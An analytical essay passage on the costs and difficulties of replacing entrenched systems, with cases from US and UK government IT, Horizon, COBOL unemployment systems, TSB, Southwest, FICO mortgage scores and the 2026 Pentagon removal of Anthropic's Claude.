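American agencies spend more than $100 billion a year on IT and typically report that about 80% of it goes on operating and maintaining existing systems. For the 2025 fiscal year, 24 agencies planned to spend about $83 billion this way, or 79% of the total. This category covers every system already in use, including new ones, so it overstates the cost of legacy systems. The Office of Management and Budget, which oversees agencies' spending for the White House, does not require them to say which investments are legacy. The eleven worst systems together cost about $754 million a year to run, less than 1% of the $83 billion. The full cost of legacy systems is unknown but must lie between these two figures.

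A high percentage spent on operation is not necessarily a bad sign either, because a new system's costs move from development to operation once an agency finishes a replacement. An agency that had modernised everything and was building nothing new would report 100%. But a high percentage leaves little money for change, and it has been high for a long time. GAO's *Information Technology* (2016) put the share at about 75% for 2015 and found that spending on development and modernisation was falling.

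Modernisation is also slow to pay for itself. According to GAO's *Technology Modernization Fund* (2026), a federal fund had put about $1.03 billion into 68 projects by June 2025. Twenty-four of the projects were expected to save a total of $1.06 billion, but savings so far came to $13.5 million, from eleven projects. Some projects were never meant to save money, and many of the others are expected to do so later.

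Delaying a replacement can also cost money. The Department of Education's student aid office estimated that keeping one legacy system longer than planned would cost at least $26.5 million. But agencies often lack even rough figures for deciding whether to replace a system. The Department of Agriculture spends $103.8 million a year on a 41-year-old payroll system and hasn't calculated what a replacement would cost or save. Without those figures, nobody can apply Liebowitz and Margolis's test of whether a better system would repay the cost of switching.

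### Britain's unranked list

The British government also has trouble counting its legacy systems. Computer Weekly's *Questions over size of government's legacy IT estate pose AI adoption issues* (2025) reported that an estimated 28% of central government systems were legacy in 2024, but that the responsible department did not know the total number. The count also depends on the definition of legacy. According to the same article, the head of a company that runs data centres for the public sector told MPs that the government's carbon emissions figures treat all IT outside the public cloud as legacy, even if it is new.

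The government had identified 72 legacy systems as the highest risk. In March 2025, 21 of them still had no funding for repairs, according to the Public Accounts Committee's *Use of AI in government* (2025). The committee, a group of MPs who examine public spending, was worried because AI tools need good data and compatible systems. The total number of legacy systems is unknown, so the share in the highest-risk group can't be calculated.

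In December 2025 the Public Accounts Committee asked the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology to decide within six months which legacy systems to investigate first. In February 2026 the department sent it a confidential dataset that scored systems from 1 to 6 on seven criteria. In the accompanying *Letter from the Permanent Secretary* (Public Accounts Committee, 2026), the department warned MPs not to treat the scores as a ranking, because they measured how bad a system's condition was and not how much depended on it. The data was also incomplete because some organisations had not replied, the department had never asked others, and the Ministry of Defence's systems were secret. Nobody had updated the scores during 2025.

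The chair of the Public Accounts Committee, Geoffrey Clifton-Brown, answered in April that he "would have thought that you already had sufficient information" to set priorities. In May the department's top official, Emran Mian, replied in the *Letter from the Department of Science, Innovation and Technology* (2026) that the department did not, because a system's severity score did not reliably show where staff were wasting the most time on manual workarounds or duplicated work. The department would ask other departments for their own priorities instead of drawing up a central list.

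Both sides have a point. The committee did not need a perfect ranking to start with the obvious cases, and the government had already chosen 72 systems. But Mian's objection also applies to GAO's scores, which show that a system is old and exposed but not whether replacing it would help the people who use it. A separate letter to the Public Accounts Committee that month postponed better measurement of legacy technology until autumn 2026.

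Mian also reported that the environment department had used AI tools to repair old code and had done nine months of work in four weeks. The nine months is presumably an estimate of the time needed without the tools. Four more organisations are now trying them. If the result holds, finding out what the old code is for will make up more of the cost of replacement, because rewriting it will cost less.

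### A fourth attempt at one health record

The US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), which provides health care to more than 9 million people, has kept their records in a system called VistA for more than thirty years. VistA is costly to maintain and poor at exchanging records with military hospitals and outside doctors, and VA has been trying to modernise it since 2001. *VA Electronic Health Record Modernization* (Harris, 2026), GAO testimony to Congress, lists three attempts that VA abandoned: HealtheVet, the integrated Electronic Health Record and VistA Evolution. VA took a different approach each time and gave up because of poor planning, high costs and undelivered features.

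The fourth attempt began in June 2017, when VA decided to buy the commercial product that the Department of Defense was already installing, which would put both departments' patient records in a single system. VA signed a contract with Cerner in May 2018, and Oracle bought Cerner in 2022. The first medical centre, in Spokane, Washington, switched over in October 2020. VA paused in 2021 to deal with problems there, then went ahead at four more sites in 2022, where users reported risks to patient safety and an unreliable system. In April 2023 it stopped deployments everywhere except at a hospital it runs jointly with the military, so that it could fix the problems at the first five sites.

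Defense finished installing the same product in March 2024, about seven years after it started. The comparison is loose because the two departments configure the product differently and treat different patients, but it suggests that much of VA's trouble came from fitting the product to the way its hospitals work. Bresnahan and Greenstein's mainframe users had the same kind of difficulty.

VA has moved much faster this year. It switched 13 medical centres to the new record system in six months and plans 26 more in 2027, according to GAO's November 2026 testimony, *VA Electronic Health Record Modernization*. VA officials say the first four of the 13, in Michigan, are generally meeting their performance targets, but a survey of users is not yet complete. Graham's *VA physicians' and dentists' association urges pause in new health record system* (2026) reports that the association wants a halt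 until there have been independent safety reviews and repairs at the existing sites.

Nine years into the fourth attempt, 19 of about 170 sites use the new system. VA intends to finish by 2031, which would require switching about 31 sites a year after 2027, more than twice this year's number. GAO found in November that VA still had no complete master schedule. VA also has to keep VistA running until the last site switches.

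The cost is even harder to estimate than the date. In 2022 the Institute for Defense Analyses estimated the total at $49.8 billion, with $32.7 billion for installing the system over 13 years and the rest for running it for 15 years. VA had committed about $13.84 billion by March 2025, when six sites were using the system, though some of that paid for equipment and preparation at other sites. VA's latest estimate is $56.5 billion, but auditors are still waiting for the records behind that figure (Oliverio, 2026, *VA raised Oracle's contract cap to $27B*).

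VA has also been seeking to extend Oracle's contract through 2031 (Graham, 2026, *VA seeks to extend its Oracle health record contract through 2031*). VA developed VistA itself, so replacing it with Oracle's system creates a new dependence on a supplier. Leaving Oracle becomes more expensive with each site that switches.

The Federal Aviation Administration started too late on replacing its air traffic control systems. It judged 105 of the 138 unsustainable or potentially unsustainable, and 58 of those had critical effects on the safety and efficiency of US airspace. GAO found in 2024 that the agency had not yet started replacing some of the most critical ones, and that its modernisation projects took more than twelve years on average after planning. GAO attributed the delays partly to the agency not dividing the work into manageable segments. An AI project that took as long would probably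 outlast several of the models it was built on.

### Horizon

Horizon is the accounting system in the UK Post Office's branches, most of which are run by self-employed sub-postmasters. It came from a failed project to pay benefits by card. In 1996 the Post Office and the benefits ministry hired ICL, a company in the Fujitsu group, to build the system. Ministers dropped the card in 1999, and the Post Office kept the rest of the system to automate its counters.

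Errors in Horizon made money appear to be missing from branches when it was not. Sub-postmasters' contracts made them responsible for shortfalls, and the Post Office treated Horizon's figures as proof. Between 1999 and 2015, courts convicted more than 900 people in cases that involved the system. Fujitsu's engineers knew of faults from early on. In 2013 Second Sight, a firm the Post Office had hired to investigate, reported defects that had affected 76 branches. The Post Office kept defending the system until it lost in the High Court in December 2019.

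In that case, *Bates v Post Office*, Mr Justice Fraser found that the original version of Horizon, which branches used until 2010, was "not remotely robust". The next version still had many bugs, but the one introduced in 2017 was much better. Horizon became more reliable as it aged, so an audit that treated age as a sign of risk would have missed it when it was fairly new and doing the most damage.

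The prosecutions also gave the Post Office a reason to defend Horizon that would not appear in an ordinary list of dependencies. Admitting that the figures were unreliable would cast doubt on every conviction that relied on them. Any institution that uses a system's output to penalise people has a similar reason to defend the system. A benefits office that stopped someone's payments because of an AI system's label would find it awkward to announce a month later that the labels were wrong.

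Even after the judgment, the Post Office could not switch Horizon off, because thousands of branches needed it to trade. It set out to build a successor itself, at an expected cost of £180 million. By 2024 the estimate had reached about £1.1 billion, and the work might not be finished until 2030. The Post Office then gave up building the system in-house and turned to outside suppliers. In 2025 Fujitsu was still running Horizon under an extended contract.

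### COBOL and the unemployment claims of 2020

The histories of Horizon and the VA's records each describe a single institution, so they can't show what would have happened with different software. American unemployment insurance allows a better comparison because every state runs its own system. All of these systems once used COBOL, and by 2020, 22 states had moved to something newer while 28 still used it. In March of that year, all fifty states received a record number of claims because of the pandemic.

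Navarrete (2026), in *COBOLing Together UI Benefits*, used this to estimate what old systems cost the economy. The measure is spending on credit and debit cards, relative to January 2020 and adjusted for the season. The basic calculation compares how spending changed in the two groups of states after the emergency declaration of March 13, 2020:

effect = change in COBOL states − change in other states

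Spending in the two groups of states moved together before the declaration. From then until the end of the year, it fell 4.1 percentage points further in the COBOL states. This difference is due to the unemployment systems if spending in the two groups would otherwise have continued to move together.

But COBOL states were more likely to vote Democratic, and people there were more cautious about the virus and stayed at home more. So Navarrete controlled for each state's Republican vote share in 2016, which reduced the gap to 2.8 points, the main estimate. Adding Covid cases and deaths made no difference. Controlling for five more characteristics, such as poverty and education, reduced the gap to 2.6 points, and controlling for the unemployment rate reduced it to 2.4. The gap was widest eleven weeks after the declaration and had not closed by the end of December.

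After the declaration, the share of claims paid more than 70 days late also rose by 2.1 percentage points more in COBOL states than in other states. That difference seems too small to explain a drop of nearly 3% in total card spending. Navarrete points out that the delay data covers only claims that were successfully filed, so it misses the days people spent trying to file and the people who gave up. Local businesses also lost the money that households would have spent if they had received their benefits. These explanations are reasonable, but vote share is a rough measure of caution about the virus, so some of the 2.8 points may still reflect people staying at home.

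Navarrete converts the estimate into a loss of at least $40 billion in GDP, counting only April to July 2020 and only the kinds of spending people usually do by card. Applying the same average from the declaration to the end of December would give nearly $100 billion, so the result depends heavily on the period chosen. Navarrete suggests that all 28 states could have modernised for less than $500 million in total, based on one Wisconsin contract worth up to $16.5 million. This assumes that the contract stays within budget and that other states would pay about the same. Given the experience of VA and the Post Office, $500 million looks optimistic, but even ten times as much would be well below $40 billion.

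The old systems also affected the law. Congress wanted to raise benefits as a percentage of each person's previous wages, but changing the state systems to do this would have taken too long. Congress instead added a flat $600 a week for claimants in every state, a rule designed around what the slowest systems could do. As a result, the typical claimant received more from unemployment benefits than from their former job.

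Governments and newspapers blamed COBOL for the delays. Mar Hicks, a historian of computing, disputes this in an essay that Bunk excerpted as *Built to Last*. Programmers Hicks interviewed said that good COBOL is easy to read, even decades later, and that people mock it for its age but do not mock C, which dates from 1972. Hicks thinks much of the contempt comes from programmers who wanted their work to look difficult.

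Some evidence also suggests that the failures were in newer components. The errors on New Jersey's claims website came from Java, a more recent language than COBOL, according to an April 2020 article reposted on Common Dreams (2025), so some claimants may have been stuck before their claims reached a COBOL system. Boing Boing's *Why COBOL will never die* (2020) quotes a similar account, in which the COBOL mainframes "were responding within milliseconds".

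Hicks's objection weakens Navarrete's estimate less than it might seem to, because Navarrete agrees that COBOL can do anything a modern language can. Navarrete uses COBOL as a marker for a neglected system, which may also have a poor website, tangled code and too few people able to change it. Wisconsin's system had about 8.6 million lines of code, built up over fifty years. In 2020 it rejected more than 250,000 claims, and the unit that dealt with them by hand grew from 16 people to 140. The estimate covers the combined effect of these problems, so a state cannot use it to decide whether to rewrite its COBOL, rebuild its website or hire more staff.

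Figures from before the pandemic also support Hicks. In 2019, fewer than 2.5% of claims in either group of states were more than 70 days late, and the COBOL states had the smaller share. Owners tend to replace bad systems early, so the ones that survive for decades are often good at their routine work. The COBOL systems fell behind when the number of claims and the rules changed at the same time. Newer systems struggled too. In both groups, more than 15% of claims were over 70 days late in every month from July to December 2020. An official assessing whether an old system is a danger would learn more from how long its last rule change took than from its age.

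New Jersey has launched a new unemployment system since its governor publicly admitted that the state was running out of COBOL programmers. The new system is easier for claimants to use but still relies on a mainframe running COBOL, according to a 2026 WIRED article carried by Magzter.

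## What companies and credit scores show about replacement

The government record may be a useful guide to what will happen to AI in business, even though a bank's customers can leave and people claiming unemployment benefit in New Jersey cannot take their claim to another state's system. Two companies with plenty of competitors still had trouble with replacement. The British bank TSB replaced its systems badly in 2018, and Southwest Airlines was harmed in 2022 by not having replaced one. The American mortgage market is a closer comparison to AI, because lenders there kept using a predictive model for many years after better versions existed.

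### TSB's weekend move

TSB split from Lloyds Banking Group in June 2014, but its accounts stayed on Lloyds's computers under a contract that could run until July 2024. The *Final Notice* (2022) from the Prudential Regulation Authority, one of TSB's two regulators, describes the Lloyds platform as stable and resilient. TSB still had reasons to leave: the contract would end, changes to the platform cost more and took longer than TSB wanted, and the regulator made TSB hold extra capital because it depended on another major bank.

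The contract allowed TSB either to have another firm run a copy of the Lloyds platform or to move to a different one. Outside advisers recommended the copy in December 2014, and the board agreed. TSB was then bought by the Spanish bank Sabadell, which expected to save about £160 million a year by moving TSB onto its own platform, Proteo, and wanted to finish by the end of 2017. TSB had until 2024 to leave Lloyds, but its planners worked backwards from the 2017 date, which came from the financial case for the takeover. TSB planned to build a new banking platform and move onto it in two years, although nobody in Britain had built one in under three.

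Sabadell had already moved seven banks onto Proteo, usually by transferring all the data in one weekend. Those banks had joined a platform that was already running, but TSB needed a British version, which Sabadell's IT subsidiary, SABIS, had to build in new data centres with help from 85 other suppliers.

TSB moved a few services early, including cash machines and the mobile app, and left nearly everything else for a single weekend. It had sensible reasons. A staged move between two operators would have been difficult and expensive, TSB believed Lloyds would resist it, and customers with accounts on both platforms could not have seen them all in one place. But with a single move, TSB could not return to the Lloyds platform once the data had moved. The directors had discussed this danger in December 2015.

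The new platform ran on two data centres that shared the work, so that one could carry on if the other failed. TSB had planned to test both together under heavy use. A few weeks before the move, SABIS proposed testing only one, and TSB's IT department agreed informally, without recording the decision or telling the board. According to the Financial Conduct Authority's *Final Notice* (2022), the department had considered the risk that a full test would disrupt services already running on the platform, but not the risk of skipping it. A review that TSB commissioned from the law firm Slaughter and May, quoted by Tech Monitor, found that TSB had no separate environment for such tests. Moving some services early was supposed to make the main move safer, but it hindered testing because the tests had to run on the platform those services were using.

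The final test report said that because the tests had used half the equipment, "live production performance is expected to be better than under test conditions". But the two centres, which should have been identical, had different settings in some places. The Financial Conduct Authority concluded that the full test would probably have exposed the problem.

Other checks were weaker than they looked. About 2,000 staff tested the new banking system, but they had too few accounts between them to strain it. Executives asked the risk team to stop its oversight two weeks before the move, so that it would not distract people or raise new tasks that nobody had time to complete. SABIS's letter confirming it was ready partly described work it still expected to do. In the last crisis rehearsal, TSB assumed it could fix everything within a few days and did not require SABIS to take part.

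TSB switched over on the weekend of 20–22 April 2018. The data arrived intact, but many customers could not log in. Their calls overloaded the call centres, and they then queued in branches whose systems were also failing. Up to 1.9 million customers could not bank online, some for several weeks, according to BBC News' *TSB lacked common sense before IT meltdown, says report*. TSB did not get back to normal until 10 December. By the following April it had received 225,492 complaints about the move and paid £32.7 million in redress.

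The wider cost was about ten times that, at £330.2 million for 2018 according to TSB (2019), including £49.1 million in fraud and operational losses and £122.4 million for extra staff and advisers to repair the systems. The total equals about two years of the savings Sabadell had hoped for. TSB provisionally recovered £153 million from SABIS, but Sabadell also owned SABIS, so much of that money may only have moved within the group. In 2022 the regulators fined TSB a combined £48.65 million. The Prudential Regulation Authority later fined the bank's former chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, about £82,000, which the Bank of England said reflected a 30% discount.

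Slaughter and May concluded that the platform had not been ready and criticised the board for lacking common sense. In its reply, TSB (2019) cited nine successful rehearsals and transition events, the staff pilot, and written assurances from executives and suppliers. The regulators' findings give both sides some support. The directors received a lot of evidence, including a 972-page memo, but nobody flagged the untested data centre to them as a risk. They could still have asked why a project that kept falling behind would meet its new date.

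The platform did eventually work. In early 2019, TSB reported that its branches could open a current account in half the time it took on the old system. But Santander UK completed its purchase of TSB on 30 April 2026 and plans to move the bank to Santander's systems in late 2027, this time gradually, according to Economía Digital's *Santander UK inicia el proceso para transferir el negocio de TSB* (2026). If Santander keeps to that plan, TSB will have used the platform for less than ten years.

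### Southwest's missing crews

Southwest Airlines used software to reassign pilots and flight attendants when something disrupted its timetable. A cancelled flight leaves its crew in the wrong city, so their next flight needs another crew, which may have to come from a third flight. The software had handled a normal day's worth of these problems for years.

Winter Storm Elliott reached much of the United States just before Christmas 2022, and Southwest had to cancel flights faster than its crew-scheduling software could handle. A new crew plan is only useful if the airline knows where its crews are, but the records fell behind because there were so many late changes. Schedulers had to find people by telephone and match them to flights by hand. This was harder because Southwest's aircraft fly from city to city instead of returning to a few large hubs, which saves money but scatters the crews.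 Other airlines recovered within days, while Southwest had to cut its timetable to about a third of normal to get crews and aircraft back in position.

Muntean and Isidore (2023) reported in *Southwest hit by record $140M fine for holiday service meltdown in 2022* that Southwest cancelled nearly 17,000 flights, almost half its schedule, over ten days and stranded more than two million people. The COBOL unemployment systems had failed in much the same way in 2020.

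The pilots' union had been warning about the weakness in Southwest's scheduling technology for years, and in October 2021 the airline cancelled about 2,000 flights over a few days when crews ended up out of position. But a manager deciding whether to replace the software would also have seen it get through most storms. Keeping it carried a small chance, each winter, of a very large loss, which is easy to leave out of an annual budget.

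In December 2023 the US Department of Transportation imposed a $140 million penalty on Southwest Airlines, its largest ever for consumer protection violations. The penalty was for slow refunds, late flight notifications and poor customer service, not for running outdated software. Southwest got $33 million of credit for frequent-flyer points it had already given to passengers and $72 million for promising $90 million in future vouchers, which left $35 million to pay in three instalments. The department's *Consent Order* (2025) waived the last $11 million because Southwest had spent $112.4 million on its operations control centre, partly on software for getting crews and aircraft back in place after a disruption. That reduced the cash fine to $24 million. Refunds and reimbursements cost Southwest over $600 million, according to FOX 4's *Southwest Airlines reaches $140 million settlement for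 December 2022 flight-canceling meltdown*.

Southwest has invested more than $1 billion in its operations since the failure. Among the ten largest US airlines, it ranked sixth for punctuality and eighth for completing its flights in 2022, and third for both in the first nine months of 2025. The department credits the investment and may well be right, but the comparison is skewed in Southwest's favor because the 2022 figures include the December collapse and the 2025 figures stop before the winter holidays. Southwest's performance in another storm of the same size would be a better test.

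### The credit score that mortgage rules kept in use

A FICO score is a number between 300 and 850 that estimates how likely someone is to repay a loan. The company, also called FICO, derives the formula from the records of past borrowers, so the score is a predictive model in the same broad sense as the AI that sorts letters. Most American mortgage lenders sell their loans to two companies under federal control, Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, which bundle them into securities for investors. For decades these two companies accepted only old versions of the score, known as Classic FICO, although FICO had long since released newer versions and a rival, VantageScore, had its own scores.

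Each group in this chain depended on the old score. Lenders had written it into their software and approval rules. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac used it to decide which loans to buy and what fees to charge. Investors used it to forecast how many borrowers would default or repay early, based on what had happened to earlier loans with similar scores. The Federal Housing Administration (FHA), which insures mortgages for borrowers with smaller deposits, also relied on it.

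Nobody could simply swap in a new formula, because the fee tables were based on the old scores. In an invented example, a table charges 1% for scores from 720 to 739 and 0.75% from 740 up. A borrower with a Classic score of 742 gets 735 from a newer model. The fee on a $300,000 loan rises by $750, though the borrower's finances haven't changed. To keep the fees fair, someone has to work out which new score carries the same risk of default as an old 740, and redraw the table. If lenders may choose between the models, they also have a reason to submit whichever score earns the lower fee, which leaves investors with riskier loans than they would expect from the scores. Regulators announced new pricing along with the new scores in April 2026, according to ABA Banking Journal's *HUD, FHFA roll out plans for new credit scoring in mortgages* (2026).

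The Federal Housing Finance Agency (FHFA), which regulates Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, has been trying to admit newer scores since Congress told it to set up a process for doing so:

- **2018:** Congress passes the Credit Score Competition Act.
- **October 2022:** FHFA approves two newer models, FICO 10T and VantageScore 4.0, and plans to require both on every loan.
- **July 2025:** FHFA announces that lenders will instead be able to choose between VantageScore 4.0 and Classic FICO.
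- **December 2025:** FICO agrees to the publication of past 10T scores, according to Fannie Mae.
- **April 22, 2026:** Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac change their rules to accept VantageScore 4.0, starting with 21 lenders, as MBA Newslink's *Breaking Advocacy Update* reported. The FHA announces that it will permit both newer models.
- **July 1, 2026:** Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac publish FICO 10T scores for old loans, along with more VantageScore data.
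- **September 9, 2026:** They open VantageScore 4.0 to all their approved lenders, according to FHFA.

The April approvals were the first for new models in decades, according to Orrick's *Fannie Mae, Freddie Mac, and FHA announce new credit score models* (2026). Eight years after the Act, the market has gained a second model, but Classic FICO is still in use and lenders may keep using it. FICO 10T will follow only "at a later date", according to Freddie Mac's *Credit Score Models and Reports Initiative*.

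The July data release addressed one of the harder problems: investors had no record of how loans with a given FICO 10T score turned out. The two companies published the scores for loans they had acquired between April 2013 and September 2025, whose later history investors could look up. This works like parallel running, except that the new model scores old cases whose outcomes are already known. Nunes (2026), in *GSEs Release Historical FICO 10T Data, Expand VantageScore 4.0 file*, pointed out that lenders can use the data to compare the newer models with Classic FICO.

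It is harder to say whether the delay was a mistake. Converting every table and forecast costs money, and slightly better predictions might not be worth the expense. Liebowitz and Margolis argued that the owner of a better technology can pay people to adopt it early, but VantageScore could not have won lenders over this way, because Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac would have refused to buy the resulting loans. In *Homebuying Advances into New Era of Credit Score Competition* (2026), FHFA blames the old arrangement for years of rising prices. The agency is promoting its own policy, but a supplier whose product the rules require has little reason to keep its price down.

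Institutions could come to depend on a language model in the same ways. If the benefits office's system gave each letter an urgency score from 0 to 100, other teams might write "answer within a day if above 70" into their procedures. A score of 70 from a successor model would mean something different, so the office would have to run old letters through both models to find the new threshold. The change would be easier than it was for mortgages. An experienced clerk can judge a letter in minutes, whereas a lender may wait years to learn whether a borrower defaults. The office also controls most of its own procedures, while no single lender could change the procedures of the mortgage market.

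The greater difference is that lenders could stay with Classic FICO for decades because FICO kept supplying it, while the office has to switch when its supplier retires the model. This protects the office from keeping a model out of habit, but the "above 70" rule can stay in the procedures after the model changes. If nobody checks what 70 means under the new model, urgent letters may start to wait.

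### Comparing companies with governments

No dataset samples system replacements evenly across companies and governments, so we can't reliably say which keep old systems longer or fail more often when replacing them. Outsiders usually learn about a company's systems only after customers have been harmed and a regulator has investigated. Sabadell's seven earlier migrations appear in the British regulators' account only because the next one went wrong.

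The cases show that competition is not enough to prevent entrenchment, and they suggest that this is partly because customers exert little pressure. About 80,000 TSB customers moved their accounts elsewhere in 2018, compared with about 50,000 the year before. The extra 30,000 were less than 1% of the bank's customers, and around 140,000 people opened accounts or switched to it in the same year. The pressure is even weaker before a failure, since passengers choosing a flight cannot see how an airline schedules its crews. Commercial users in Bresnahan and Greenstein's much larger mainframe study were also often slow to move.

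Companies may recover faster once a failure starts to cost them money. TSB was back to normal in under eight months, and Southwest put more than $1 billion into its operations within three years. The Post Office, by contrast, was still paying Fujitsu to run Horizon almost six years after losing in the High Court. But TSB was repairing a platform it had just built, while the Post Office had to find a new one, so the comparison is weak evidence about the effect of public ownership.

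Takeovers are a clearer difference between companies and tax authorities. Both of TSB's new owners had their own platform and a financial reason to move the bank onto it, and a tax authority never faces such a buyer. A takeover can end a company's dependence on an old system that managers would have kept for years. It can also set the deadline for replacement before anyone knows how long the work will take, as Sabadell's did. A company that builds a language model into its daily work may also have to replace it after a takeover, even if the model is current and working well, because the new owner already has a contract with another supplier.

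## How the US military replaced one AI model in 2026

A customer can also drop a supplier whose model is current and working well. On February 27, 2026, President Trump ordered the US government to stop using Claude, Anthropic's AI model, and gave the Department of Defense six months to remove it. Staff there used Claude to analyse intelligence and help plan operations. The day after the order, the United States and Israel attacked Iran. The department says it finished the removal in just over seven months.

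Anthropic had refused to let the department use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous weapons, arguing that the law had not caught up with AI surveillance and that Claude was not reliable enough for such weapons. The department demanded the right to "all lawful uses", arguing that a supplier should not restrict the military's lawful use of a critical tool. When they could not agree, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated the company a supply-chain risk, which barred contractors from using its products in military work. In August, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found the designation unlawful (*Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment*, 2026). But in September, an appeals court voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation under another law (Deutscher, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon's Claude ban*, 2026).

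### How Claude became the only choice

American intelligence and defence agencies have used Claude since 2024. That November, Anthropic announced a partnership with Amazon Web Services and Palantir, which sells data-analysis software to governments, to bring Claude onto networks approved for classified information, according to Genbeta's *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic* (2026). The Pentagon vetted Anthropic for 18 months before clearing it to support classified projects. From March 2025, staff used Claude Gov, a version for national security work, through the partners' platforms. In July 2025, the Pentagon awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

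Until early 2026, no frontier model (one of the most capable models of its time) other than Anthropic's had clearance for classified work. In *Top Pentagon official recalls the 'whoa moment'* (Ma, 2026), Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, acknowledged that Anthropic had become "deeply embedded". Other AI companies had been less aggressive about placing engineers with customers.

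Meanwhile, more tools and workflows came to use the model. Palantir's Maven Smart System, a platform for intelligence analysis and weapons targeting, used Claude to sort and analyse information. Some of Maven's prompts and workflows came from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Defence contractors also built Claude into their own products.

Senior officials seem not to have realized how much the military depended on Claude until January 2026. After American forces captured Nicolás Maduro in Venezuela, Anthropic asked Palantir whether the operation had involved Claude. Anthropic called the question routine, but Palantir and the department took it as a sign that they might lose access. Michael recalled wondering what would happen if the software went down or refused a request in the next fight, and told Hegseth that the department had no alternative. An inventory of dependencies would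 have revealed this a year earlier.

At a meeting on February 24, Hegseth told Anthropic that the department had many other vendors to choose from. Other vendors were on the market, but the department did not yet have many to choose from on its classified networks. Elon Musk's xAI had only just agreed to terms for classified use that week, and Google and OpenAI were still in talks, according to *Trump orders U.S. government to stop using Anthropic* (Ma, 2026).

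### Three deadlines

Trump's six months would have ended on August 27, but on March 6 the department's chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, sent senior leaders a memo that allowed 180 days, until September 2. CBS News reported that the memo covered systems for nuclear weapons, missile defence and cyber warfare, and that contractors had to stop using Anthropic's products on defence work within the same period. Only Davies could grant exemptions. Reuters reported in *Pentagon opens door to exempt Anthropic use beyond 6-month ramp-down, memo says* (2026) that exemptions were for critical activities where "no viable alternative exists", and that any unit requesting one had to submit a plan for reducing the risk.

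Breaking Defense (2026) then obtained a second memo from Davies, dated April 2. It was almost identical to the first, except that it omitted the description of Anthropic as an unacceptable supply-chain risk and restarted the 180-day period. That moved the deadline to September 29, also the date on the official website for reporting compliance.

Some accounts describe the removal as more than a month late, counting from the first deadline at the end of August. The department later gave itself an extra month. An official announced on October 5 that the department had stopped using Anthropic's products, which was 39 days after the first deadline but only six days after the last one. The department may have stopped before the announcement, in time for the final deadline.

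### Early estimates and reluctant users

Early estimates of how long the replacement would take ranged from minutes to 18 months, largely because people were estimating different things. A source close to Palantir told Scientific American that it was simple to take out one model and install another (*How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?*). Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, expected it to take more than a month just to start moving off the Anthropic products in use against Iran (Bloomberg Government, *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says*, 2026).

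The longest estimates were for recertification, the process of approving a changed system for military use. In a Reuters report carried by Air Force Times, one contractor thought this could take months. Joe Saunders, who runs the security company RunSafe and has helped the military adopt AI chatbots, said it could take 12 to 18 months when a new system replaced an existing one. Counting from March 2026, recertification would have ended between March and September 2027.

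The department said it finished well before then. Most of the changes may have counted as putting a new model into an approved system, which might need a lighter review than a new system. Or the department may have shortened its reviews because of the deadline. These possibilities have very different implications for safety, and public statements do not show which is right.

Many users were reluctant to give Claude up. One IT contractor told Reuters that career technology staff hated the order because they "had finally gotten operators comfortable using AI". Some staff delayed because they were still using Claude to build automated workflows, and developers did not want to lose the agents they had made to search large amounts of data. An official said people were complying because nobody wanted to end their career over the order.

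Others delayed because they expected the dispute to end. The chief information officer of one federal agency planned to go slowly, expecting a settlement before the six months were up. Contractors had to decide whether to move fully to a rival or to remove Claude in a way that let them restore it quickly. It made some sense to keep that option open, because the legal case outlasted the removal. In late October a group of former officials was still asking the appeals court to reconsider, according to *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider decision* (Vincent, 2026). But an office that expects the old model to return has little reason to rebuild its work properly around the new one.

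### The move to other suppliers

Within hours of Anthropic's blacklisting, OpenAI announced an agreement to supply models for classified networks. With xAI's earlier agreement, the department had agreements with two alternative suppliers by early March, and it was trying to add Google. Putting the models to work was taking much longer than signing the agreements. In June the department was still testing models from all three companies as replacements on classified systems, as Tech Times reported in *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026).

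On September 10 Michael told reporters that about 90% of the work had moved and that the rest would follow by the end of the month, according to *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026). He did not specify whether the percentage referred to systems, users or the volume of requests. If nine small tools had moved and one large one had not, 90% of the systems would have moved but perhaps only half of the work. The remaining 10% might also include the work that was hardest to move.

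After the October 5 announcement, Palantir's chief technology officer, Shyam Sankar, said in a television interview that the department had already replaced Claude with no effect on operations. According to *Palantir's Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic's AI* (Stan, 2026), he listed the replacements as models from xAI, OpenAI and Google, and open-weight models such as Nvidia's Nemotron, which customers can download and run themselves. Application developers choose among them.

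### When Maven stopped using Claude

Officials and the BBC's sources disagree about when the military replaced Claude in Maven, the most important system involved. On September 10 Michael said that all of the Maven and Palantir work had moved "months ago". But according to Genbeta's account of the BBC's reporting, Claude was still in Maven in late September. Former department officials and contractors, most of them anonymous, said the military had used Claude until then for research, intelligence work and operations against Iran.

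Both accounts could be partly true. Maven is a large platform, and Palantir could have made another model the default months earlier while leaving Claude available for particular workflows. An official might call that a completed move, while a contractor who still saw Claude used every day would not. Michael may also have exaggerated, or the sources may have had outdated information.

Michael's version is possible given the earlier reports, but they leave little time for the switch. If the department was still testing rival models on classified systems in early June, and Maven had moved "months" before September 10, the switch probably happened in June or early July. Perhaps Maven moved before the other systems. *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출* (정, 2026), another account of the BBC's reporting, attributes the delay to the number of systems that contained Claude. That would explain why the whole removal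 took until autumn, but it doesn't show whether Maven was among the last to finish.

The disagreement matters to anyone using the case as a benchmark. If Maven had moved off Claude by July, replacing the model in a complex platform took about four months. If Maven still relied on Claude in late September, the replacement took about seven months, and the official in charge either did not know Claude was still in use or did not say so. Access logs showing which model handled each request would settle the question, but the department has not released any.

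### What was quick and what was slow

Installing another model was the quick part of the switch, and Claude's limited role on classified networks probably helped. Lauren Kahn, a Georgetown University researcher and former Pentagon official, told Scientific American that Claude worked more like a chatbot than an independent agent, sat "on top" of existing software, and had no connection to anything that could fire a weapon. If Claude had controlled equipment directly, the department would have had to retest that equipment too.

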